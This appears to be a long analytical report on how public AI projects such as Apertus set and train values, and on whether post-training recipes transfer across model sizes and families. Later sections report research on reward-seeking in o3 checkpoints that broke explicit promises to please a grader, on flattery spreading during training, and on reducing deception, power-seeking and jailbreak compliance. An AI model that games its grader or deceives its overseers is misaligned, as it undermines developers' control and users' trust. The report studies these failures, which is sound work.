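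The survey does not fully support Hernández-Cano and colleagues' conclusion that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. Respondents judged whole articles, so they could not accept neutral information and reject the clause about gradual change. They saw no pairs of answers in which two principles conflicted. The survey also included nobody from other countries, where people might well have agreed just as strongly that an assistant should be accurate and avoid harm.

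In a second, more demanding task, respondents had to rank the articles. They put knowledge and reasoning standards first by a wide margin, and also ranked harm prevention and human agency high. Collective decision-making, the most distinctively Swiss of the eleven articles, ranked among the least important, along with sustainability and the handling of value conflicts.

Agreement in a survey isn't authorisation either. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, said in 2025 that it planned to let other institutions and communities revise the Charter. The 2026 version of the report still lists "societal alignment", which means collecting diverse public preferences to guide training, as future work.

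### How answers on contested subjects earned their scores

The team applied the Charter mainly in preference training, and only to prompts it considered controversial. The procedure had five steps:

1. **Find the contested prompts.** Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B rated prompts from 0 to 3 by how much a good answer would depend on the respondent's ideology. A request to multiply two numbers gets 0, and a question about whether parents may withdraw children from parts of the curriculum gets 3. With additions from two other datasets, this produced 72,698 contested prompts.
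2. **Write candidate answers.** Five Llama and Qwen models answered each prompt. Their instructions assigned them invented personas with varied backgrounds and beliefs, or a persona built on the Charter. Apertus, fresh from SFT, wrote ten more answers.
3. **Score each answer.** Qwen 3 32B read the full Charter, the prompt and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9.
4. **Compare the best.** The judge then ranked the five highest-scoring answers against one another in pairs.
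5. **Train on the results.** A method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) made high-ranking answers more likely and low-ranking ones less likely.

In the third step, the team instructed the judge to give only a number, without thinking or explaining. The team then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which separates answers that would tie if only the judge's number were used. For example, if the judge gave a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the answer got 7.1.

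For the other 380,537 prompts, 84 percent of the total, a reward model from the Chinese developer Skywork scored the answers for general quality, without reference to the Charter. The classifier in the first step therefore determined whether the Charter's standards or Skywork's applied to each prompt.

That classifier agreed with human labels of which prompts were controversial 73 percent of the time. The labelers were volunteers from ETH and EPFL, and any two of them agreed on only 66 percent of prompts. Two randomly chosen Swiss voters would probably agree less often than two academics from Zurich or Lausanne.

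#### The preference method

Where DPO compares answers in pairs, QRPO learns from each one separately, which suits a judge that gives scores. Its loss for an answer y to a prompt x is

loss = [ R − b log Z − b log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]²

π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy from after SFT. R is the proportion of the frozen model's ten answers that score no higher than y. The setting b controls how expensive it is to move away from the frozen model. The team set it to 5 divided by the length of the answer, or about 0.03 on average. Z is b(e^(1/b) − 1), a constant that keeps the probabilities consistent.

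The loss reaches zero when the ratio of the two probabilities equals e^(R/b)/Z. With b at 0.03, the target for an answer at least as good as all ten of the model's own (R = 1) is about 33 times its previous probability. The target falls to 1.2 times at R = 0.9 and 0.04 times at R = 0.8. A short run with a low learning rate may not reach these targets, but training strongly favours answers at or above the top of the model's existing range.

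R measures an answer's rank, not its score. If all ten of the model's answers to a question about immigration scored 2 out of 9, an answer scoring 3 would get the full reward, even though the judge considered it a poor fit with the Charter.

In the team's comparisons, QRPO and DPO performed about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. The comparisons measured general performance, so they don't show which method would bring a model closer to a value standard.

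#### Testing the judge

Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the judge by having Qwen 3 32B make a good answer worse in successive rounds. They suggested that the model add false facts, contradictions, typos and irrelevant material, or leave the answer unfinished. A reliable judge should score each version lower than the one before.

This tests whether the judge notices bad writing and bad reasoning, but not whether it can tell a neutral answer about the war in Ukraine from one that is fluent and accurate but one-sided. That distinction matters most on contested subjects. The same Qwen model also damaged the answers and then graded them.

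Qwen selected the contested prompts, wrote some of the candidate answers and scored all of them. Clause 3.8 requires the model to distinguish "defending fundamental rights" from taking "contested partisan positions". When a prompt concerned protests in Hong Kong, Qwen, a Chinese company's model, judged which of the two an answer was doing. The Swiss text in the judge's instructions surely changed some scores. Finding out how many would require scoring the same answers with judge models from several developers and having Swiss readers settle the disagreements.

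### What the results measure

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report benchmarks of the finished models for knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics, culture, bias and safety, but none that measures adherence to the Charter. The team did use Qwen to derive harmful scenarios and test prompts from Article 4, but says most of that material is machine-generated and tells readers to treat it as a "debug log".

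To make the missing comparison, someone would train two copies of the post-SFT model, one with the Charter's scores and one without, and give both the same new contested questions. Human readers who didn't know which copy wrote which answer would then rate the answers clause by clause. This is fairly simple, and an outside group could do it because the checkpoints and data are public.

Without that comparison, any balance in Apertus's answers could have another cause. Only 226 of the SFT examples concern the Charter, about one in 18,500. The SFT data also includes nearly 300,000 WildChat conversations, and Bhatia and colleagues found that training on WildChat made a small Llama model much more neutral on immigration without any charter. The system prompt that the team recommends for chatbots also includes a summary of the Charter, so a tester who leaves it in place can't tell whether an answer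 reflects the model's training or the prompt.

The safety results come closest to measuring compliance with Article 4. HarmBench, which Ai2 also used for Tülu 3, includes plain requests and human-written jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus gave harmful responses to 10.3 percent of the plain requests and 36.2 percent of the jailbreaks. Clause 4.3 requires the model to refuse harmful requests "even if they sound legitimate", and many jailbreaks work by making a request sound legitimate.

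The team chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks. It argues that anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, that strong refusals make a model less useful, and that whoever runs a service should add filters. These arguments are reasonable, but the decision limits the article that residents supported most strongly, and the survey had no question about that trade-off.

The researchers also tested the models by hand. Apertus usually declined to confirm false medical claims, but did so less reliably in languages with little training data. This is a problem because its developers promote its range of languages, and a value isn't fully trained in if it fails in some of them.

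### Later versions of Apertus

In June 2026 the project released Apertus Mini, a set of small models that included distilled versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, according to a presentation by Lavrovsky (2026), who leads the Apertus community. Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July (CSCS, 2026). The team trained the smaller of the two original models on 4 trillion more pretraining tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more, and added image and audio input and an optional reasoning mode. Lavrovsky also lists reinforcement learning among the additions.

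The Charter is still part of the project. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, advertises "open values" alongside open weights and data, and refers users to the "Apertus Charter" for the principles behind the model's responses. The system prompt in LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* repeats the first version's standards on accuracy, uncertainty and communication. When the model came out, the technical report with its benchmark results, training details and intermediate checkpoints was still to come, so the release alone couldn't show whether the new recipe follows the Charter more closely than the old one.

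Two changes address weaknesses in the first procedure. One concerns which models judge answers by the Charter. The first report describes only Qwen 3 32B in this role, but in slides from May 2026, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, describes "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models". Models from several developers are less likely to share one company's political biases. They may still have other biases in common, because developers train on much of the same text and often on the output of one another's models.

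The second change is access to human feedback. According to Schlag's slides, the team trained Apertus's behaviour without any direct human feedback. In September 2026 the project announced an agreement with Proton, the Swiss company behind the Lumo assistant. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus researchers will receive feedback that Lumo's users choose to share. This gives them some of the evidence that companies get from their own logs. But people who choose a privacy-focused assistant and volunteer feedback don't represent the Swiss public, so the data will probably be more useful for finding faults than for deciding what the Charter should contain.

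The institutions have some experience consulting the public more thoroughly. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI, where 40 people deliberated over four days. An accompanying survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland found that 57 percent trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities. The assembly didn't revise the Charter, but a similar one could, and its discussion would be more concrete if participants saw the model's answers.

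### Collective Constitutional AI

In an earlier project, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on those principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The participants were chosen to resemble the US adult population. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own, and contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, off-topic and hateful statements, among others. From the rest, they kept those that had support in both opinion groups identified by Polis, and reworded them as instructions that a model could use to choose between two answers.

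The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Statements that divided the two groups dropped out, including some on marginalised communities and on weighing individual liberty against the common good. The method was good at finding what people agreed on, but it left the model with little public guidance on the questions where they disagreed, the same questions Apertus's team tried to isolate.

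Anthropic trained two small models with the same procedure, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. They performed about equally well in mathematics, language understanding, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two scored similarly on a measure of political opinion. On contentious prompts, the public model tended to recast the subject in positive terms where the other refused. This is a better experiment than any in the Apertus report, because the constitution was the main difference between the models. It shows that changing the written principles can change some behaviour, though not that the public model followed each principle.

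The experiment also counts against the last step of the feasibility argument, since members of the public supplied the principles and a developer put them into practice. But the participants had no power over what came next. Anthropic's researchers and their partner chose the platform, the moderation rules, the threshold for consensus and the final wording, and the company decided what to do with the result. Anthropic had no obligation to adopt any of the principles, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

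The researchers also found the training harder than they had expected and worked closely with the colleagues who had developed Constitutional AI. The participants in 2023 could therefore hardly have had a model trained on their constitution elsewhere. Two years later, a Swiss team trained a larger model on its own principles without a frontier developer's backing, using published methods and downloadable judge models. But the Swiss public had less influence on the Charter than the American participants had on their constitution, since residents only gave their opinion of a text that researchers had already written.

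### Other public models

Few other public projects appear to have both published a value standard and trained a model to follow it. Most concentrate on languages, openness and legal compliance. These priorities reflect values too, but they don't determine what a model should refuse or how it should discuss abortion.

SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore, is a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Its developers have mostly adapted companies' open-weight models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using public instruction data and their own regional data. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that they have now adapted Apertus too. Their main value choice is to represent the region's languages and cultures well, and SEA-LION doesn't seem to have a counterpart to the Charter. If they started from Apertus's assistant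 model rather than its base model, their version may have inherited some Swiss preferences.

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, develops K2 with its partners in the LLM360 project. They released the first K2, with 65 billion parameters, in 2024 and a 70-billion-parameter successor, K2-V2, in December 2025. Their releases include data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and are nearly as complete as Ai2's. They emphasize reproducibility and reasoning ability, so outsiders can study how K2 acquired its values but have no written standard to judge those values against.

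In Europe, a group of universities and companies built EuroLLM to cover the official languages of the EU. Apertus's SFT data includes 157,318 multilingual examples from that project, so public developers now borrow from one another as well as from Ai2. OpenEuroLLM, a larger, EU-funded consortium, began a three-year programme in February 2025 to build open models that comply with the EU's AI Act and cover all the official EU languages. The programme was still under way in 2026.

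Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran HarmBench on several of these models and others from public institutions. The figures are the percentages of requests that drew a harmful response:

| Model | Lead institution | Plain requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Data and AI Authority | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European university and company group | 5.3 | 8.5 |
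| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| K2-Chat | MBZUAI and partners | 15.3 | 25.9 |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Minerva 7B | Sapienza University of Rome | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Apertus 8B | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| Teuken 7B | OpenGPT-X, a German consortium | 53.3 | 43.7 |

Public institutions' models differ widely in their refusal behaviour. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 24.7 and 41.6 percent, did worse than most of them. The table can't be used to explain the differences, because the institutions chose different data, started from different base models and had different goals. A low figure may come from careful training, from a model that refuses too much, or from one too weak to give a useful harmful answer. Apertus has the most explicit standard of any model here and is in the lower half on jailbreaks, but this is weak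 evidence about charters because its team had decided not to train for that test.

Apertus shows that an institution other than a frontier developer can write a value standard, score answers by it and train a 70-billion-parameter model on the scores. Like other case reports, it doesn't show what institutions with fewer resources could achieve. Apertus had about a hundred contributors and a national supercomputer with over 10,000 processors, while a city government might have four engineers. The known cases also make the work look easier than it is, because institutions that tried to train their own models and gave up have less reason to publish.

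Ibrahim reports that some early users called Apertus "unusable". Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with rival models but remains weak on important tasks. Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the aim isn't to compete with frontier models. That is sensible for a research programme, but it means that someone who dislikes a company's defaults may have to accept a less capable assistant to avoid them.

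### Using an open model without setting its values

Adoption figures do not show whether public bodies are taking control of AI's values. By September 2026, according to Ibrahim, Apertus had passed four million downloads, with about 70 known deployments and more than 100 derivative models. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI, an international initiative to build a public alternative to proprietary AI, chose Apertus for a prototype chatbot. The Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, describes a version fine-tuned for in-house translation in the canton of Ticino. The fine-tuning changed what the model could do, but this use did not require Ticino to decide what the model should refuse.

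Nextcloud's choice of Olmo 3 is a clearer example. Nextcloud makes collaboration software that organisations run on their own servers, and its customers include Germany's federal government and CSIC, Spain's largest public research organisation. Nextcloud now bundles the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with its component for running language models locally. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026) reports that the model earned a green rating, the best of Nextcloud's "Ethical AI" grades.

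The rating requires open-source software for training and running the model, weights that users can host themselves, and public training data. None of these requirements concerns how the model answers moral or political questions. A model trained to flatter its users or favour one party could earn a green rating if it met all three. Nextcloud also wanted a model small enough for ordinary hardware, since many of its users don't have 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

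This account comes from Ai2 and doesn't say how many of those customers have switched on Olmo 3. Customers that use it gain real independence, because they run the model on their own machines and could retrain it. Until they do, a civil servant who asks Nextcloud's assistant to summarise a complaint about police violence gets a summary shaped by the defaults Ai2 chose in Seattle and whatever defaults remain from the models Ai2 used to train it.

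## Experiments on whether recipes work at other sizes and in other model families

An institution that wants to replace a model's defaults has to rely largely on experiments with small models. Frontier models are almost certainly far larger, and they belong to different families (a family is a series of models, such as Llama or Qwen, that one developer has trained on similar data). If a method stops working when the model's size or family changes, knowing that method is a poor substitute for what a frontier developer knows.

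Researchers have tested transfer mostly on capabilities, especially mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Those results are weak evidence about whether values transfer, since a change that raises mathematics scores at every size may affect refusals at only some sizes.

### One recipe at three sizes

Tülu 3 is a rare case of a complete post-training recipe that one team ran at very different sizes. In January 2025 Ai2 added a 405-billion-parameter version, fifty times the size of the smallest, and described the work in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025). Because the base models for all three sizes come from Meta, the comparison tests whether the recipe works at different sizes, but not in different model families.

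Lambert and colleagues kept the order of the stages (SFT, DPO, then RLVR) and the general approach to data and testing. They changed several other things:

- **Learning rates.** They made smaller adjustments at each training step, following earlier practice with large Llama models. They could afford little tuning, so they did not establish that these were the best settings.
- **Prompts for RLVR.** The model already did so well on the school problems in GSM8K that they dropped them. Prompts with checkable constraints hadn't helped much in early runs, so they dropped those too and trained only on the competition problems in MATH.
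- **Length of RLVR.** They stopped after 75 steps, or about 139,000 of a planned 300,000 answers, because they ran out of computing power. Mathematics scores were still rising.
- **The helper model.** Their algorithm needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. To save computing power, they used one with only 8 billion parameters.

The largest run needed 256 processors. During RLVR, 16 of them generated answers and 240 updated the model, and each step took over half an hour. With so many processors, hardware failures forced the team to restart fairly often. The final RLVR run took about 11,800 processor-hours, compared with 2,880 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 520 for the 8-billion one. At $2 per processor-hour, the three runs would cost about $23,600, $5,800 and $1,000, not counting trial runs.

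Ai2 reports that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405 billion parameters than at the smaller sizes:

| MATH score | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 31.5 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| After DPO | 42.0 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| After RLVR | 43.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |

RLVR raised the largest model's score by 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 and 0.7 for the two smaller models. Ai2 suggests that larger models are better suited to specialised data on hard tasks. But size wasn't the only difference. The 405-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH problems, while the others trained on a mixture. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model was 0.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the largest, and the 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed during the stage. DPO had also raised the smaller models' scores by 9 and 10 points but lowered the largest model's by 3.5, so nearly half of the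 largest model's gain from RLVR made up for that loss. From SFT to the finished model, the largest model gained only 3.9 points, compared with 12.2 and 9.3 for the other two.

The safety scores, which average the same six tests of refusals, followed a different pattern:

| Safety score | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| After DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| After RLVR | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
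| Meta's assistant from the same base model | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |

DPO after SFT lowered the refusal scores of the two smaller models by six to eight points, but the largest model's by only one. DPO's effect was not weaker overall at the largest size, because it raised that model's score on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 by 19 points, close to the 21-point gain at the smallest size.

The largest model also refused less reliably right after SFT, scoring almost seven points below the 70-billion-parameter model. Lower learning rates could explain both differences, because smaller updates would teach the model fewer refusals and later undo fewer of them. One run at each size isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of the settings.

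The most sobering result for an outsider is that Tülu 3 had no safety lead over Meta's model at 405 billion parameters. It had led by 10 points at 8 billion and 12 at 70 billion, so a similar lead at 405 billion would have been a reasonable forecast. Post-training still had a large effect on refusals at that size, since Hermes 3, another assistant built on the 405-billion base model, scored only 65.8 on safety. An institution could therefore expect to influence refusals at 405 billion parameters, but not to predict from small models how its results would compare with Meta's.

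### Rewards that help only some families

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward in RLVR matters by replacing it with worse ones. They trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4 percent of a 500-problem test before training, were startling:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
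|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. OLMo 2 clearly improved only when correct answers were rewarded. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took longer to benefit from random rewards than the 7-billion-parameter version, perhaps because it had learned less in pretraining for later training to bring out.

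At the time, many RLVR papers relied mainly on experiments with Qwen. Shao and colleagues repeated two methods from these papers, one that trains on a single problem and one that rewards the majority answer. Both worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on Llama or OLMo, so tests on Qwen alone were a poor guide to how either method would do on other models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement in mathematics from random rewards to a detail of GRPO, the algorithm that Ai2 also used for Olmo 3. GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but a rare token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but the limit restricts increases only for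 rare tokens. Over many updates, the model therefore becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

Qwen2.5-Math wrote its reasoning as Python code, which it couldn't run, in 65 percent of answers before training and over 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and the others 28 percent. If those rates had stayed fixed, using code in 90 percent of answers would have raised the score to about 57.6. That accounts for only 8 points of the 21-point gain, so something else must have improved as well.

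*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the result to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 percent of each problem in the 500-problem test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also uses the same random and inverted rewards, and according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean test. A third explanation is that a strong enough model can gain from random rewards whatever its family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this kind of training mainly changes how varied a model's answers are, without extracting information from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates.

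Results depend on the task as well as the model family. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), useless rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on other tasks. The model almost never used code to solve those puzzles.

Part of the gain may also come from a poorly measured baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a trained model should at least beat the same model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Graphcore Research's commentary *Spurious Rewards* estimates that correcting the baseline would cut the gain from random rewards to about 5 points and the gain from correct ones to about 15.

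These experiments all concern mathematics, but experiments on values can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a ministry trains a Qwen model to be even-handed, using a judge's scores as the reward, and the model becomes more even-handed. If the model already tended to be even-handed, random scores might have produced the same change. Similarly, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 only on coding problems, and it still presented both sides of political issues. A convincing test of a method for shaping values would include a run with random scores and a repeat in another model family.

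### Reinforcement learning from a public starting point

The argument about contamination in Qwen is hard to settle because Alibaba hasn't published the pretraining data. Olmo 3 RL-Zero allows a cleaner test because anyone can search the Olmo 3 base model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to that base model, skipping SFT and DPO, so no intermediate stage can be responsible for what changes during the run.

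Ettinger and colleagues used this setup to check their own work, training the base model with random rewards as Shao and colleagues had. Performance didn't improve, which they take as a sign that they had removed the test questions from the training data. But OLMo 2 hadn't benefited from random rewards either, which weakens this evidence. The Olmo family may lack a behavior, like Qwen's use of code, that this kind of training can amplify. Searching the data for the test questions is a more direct check, and full openness makes it possible.

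RL-Zero can also show how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining mixtures and found that the mixture determined whether the model learned longer and more complex reasoning during RL-Zero. Two models of the same size and design can therefore respond differently to the same reward. A researcher could run a similar experiment on values by starting from checkpoints before and after midtraining.

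### Predicting a long run from its beginning

An institution that can afford only short experiments would like to know what a long one would produce. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning continues:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (M/C)^B )

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the computing used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the computing needed to make half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, M is 4,000 processor-hours and B is 2, the model reaches 0.4 after 4,000 hours, 0.52 after 8,000 and about 0.58 after 16,000. Doubling the computing again would improve the model too little to be worthwhile.

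For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted it to the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the forecast. Three repeated runs of their recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

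But these forecasts use the early part of a run to predict the rest of the same run. The researchers did not predict Scout's curve from that of the 8-billion-parameter model, and they leave scaling laws across model sizes to future work. Scout matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the compute and had a much higher ceiling. Calculating the final layer with greater numerical precision clearly helped Scout, although removing this step from the finished recipe had made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Simplifying the recipe based on the smaller model alone would therefore have removed a step that helped the larger one.

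Short runs can also rank methods in the wrong order. Training with small batches of problems looked better early on but worse later, while allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Fitting the curve helps because it estimates the ceiling separately from the speed of progress, though the team found the fits more stable when it left out roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours. The omitted portion alone is nearly three times the processor time Ai2 used for the final RLVR run of its 8-billion-parameter model, although on newer processors.

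The study took more than 400,000 processor-hours, which would cost over $800,000 even at $2 an hour. Most of the authors did the work at Meta. Khatri and colleagues write that reliance on such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", but they published the code for fitting the curves, so outsiders can use the method at whatever scale they can afford.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, across 13 models and 10 algorithms, part of the change in a model's parameters during reinforcement learning was steady enough to extrapolate from early checkpoints. Models completed by extrapolation kept more than 96 percent of their reasoning performance.

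Neither study measured the models' values. Khatri and colleagues tracked performance on mathematics and code problems like those used in training, where the reward pushes the score in one direction. There is no reason to expect a refusal rate that no reward targets to follow such a curve. In Tülu 3, RLVR lowered safety scores at two model sizes and raised them at the third.

### How reinforcement learning changes traits nobody rewarded

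Long reinforcement learning can make a model prioritize its score over what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence of this in checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-only run without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used.

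The researchers wanted to know whether a model follows its developers and users or its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Developers and users usually want the same behaviour that the grader rewards, so the researchers fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the two conflicted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used training documents rather than the prompt to instil the false beliefs because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

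An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so its honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during training, though not equally on every test. The relative influence of other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little.

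Only OpenAI could supply the checkpoints for this finding, but Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, and to a version of it trained to cheat on tests for reward. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. A university could use the same method on Olmo 3's checkpoints. But if the tendency appears only after very long training, the university might find little and wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning is harmless.

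A theory of how traits spread might let outsiders reason about training runs they can't afford. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can read off an answer, such as flattery, it becomes

change in average trait level = covariance of ω and s

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If an update makes each flattering answer 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 percent. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to earn more reward for some other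 reason. If no answer shows the trait, training of this kind can't select it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time. During training, the equation closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model. This was nearly guaranteed because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so the test mainly shows that researchers can estimate those terms from samples. Calculating ω also requires the model from after each update, so researchers can use the equation to monitor a run, but they can't use it alone to forecast what a larger model will do.

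In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, go further with a framework that divides up the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads training over a hundred kinds of task, a trick that only passes one set of coding tests gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while working out what the grader rewards earns reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it was very rare at first.

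If the prediction is right, it limits what we can learn about values from open recipes. Tülu 3's RLVR stage used three kinds of prompt for the smaller models and one for the largest. A developer that used the same algorithm on hundreds of kinds of task could produce a tendency that Tülu 3 never showed.

### Methods for reducing known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, power-seeking, social bias, giving in to users' false beliefs and complying with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model, and the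 researchers rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held. This is direct evidence that a method for changing values can transfer to a larger model, though 4.7 times 7 billion is only about 33 billion parameters. The paper also paired each failure with a single small model (for example, Gemma for deception and Llama for power-seeking), so the results don't rule out that a method depends on the model in which the agents found it.

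Chen and colleagues also worked with two larger models, a 32-billion-parameter GLM model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agents reduced all ten failures together, using a new week-long search on each model. This shows that the search works at that size, but it doesn't show that solutions found in small models carry over to larger ones.

Two features of the study limit what it implies for other values. Nearly everyone agrees that deception and compliance with jailbreaks are failures, and public tests exist for them. A parliament deciding how a model should discuss abortion has no such test to optimise. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Højmark and colleagues saw o3's behaviour change during that kind of training.

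### How close the tests come to a frontier model

Among published tests, another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to applying an open value-shaping method to a frontier model. They gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already given the checkpoint some alignment-related supervised training, but not most of its usual alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on those examples scored 65 percent on an audit in which another model tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

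The result suggests that simple, public ingredients can substantially reduce failures in a frontier model, at least the ten studied here. The 65 percent figure is probably somewhat high, because the agent had optimised against the same audit. The experiment was also a fresh search on that checkpoint, so it doesn't show that a method from a small open model would have worked unchanged. Anthropic controlled access, as OpenAI did for the o3 study, so outsiders can't test a promising method on an early Claude checkpoint without Anthropic's permission.

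OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could strengthen traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, but it did not publish the data or the scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rebuilt the method from open parts. They reproduced the main results on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b: the traits improved in new subject areas, scores on alignment tests rose, and the model became harder to corrupt with hostile role-play instructions. The results were much weaker on two models from other developers. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. They released their code, data and checkpoints, so others can test both explanations.

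### Which findings travel

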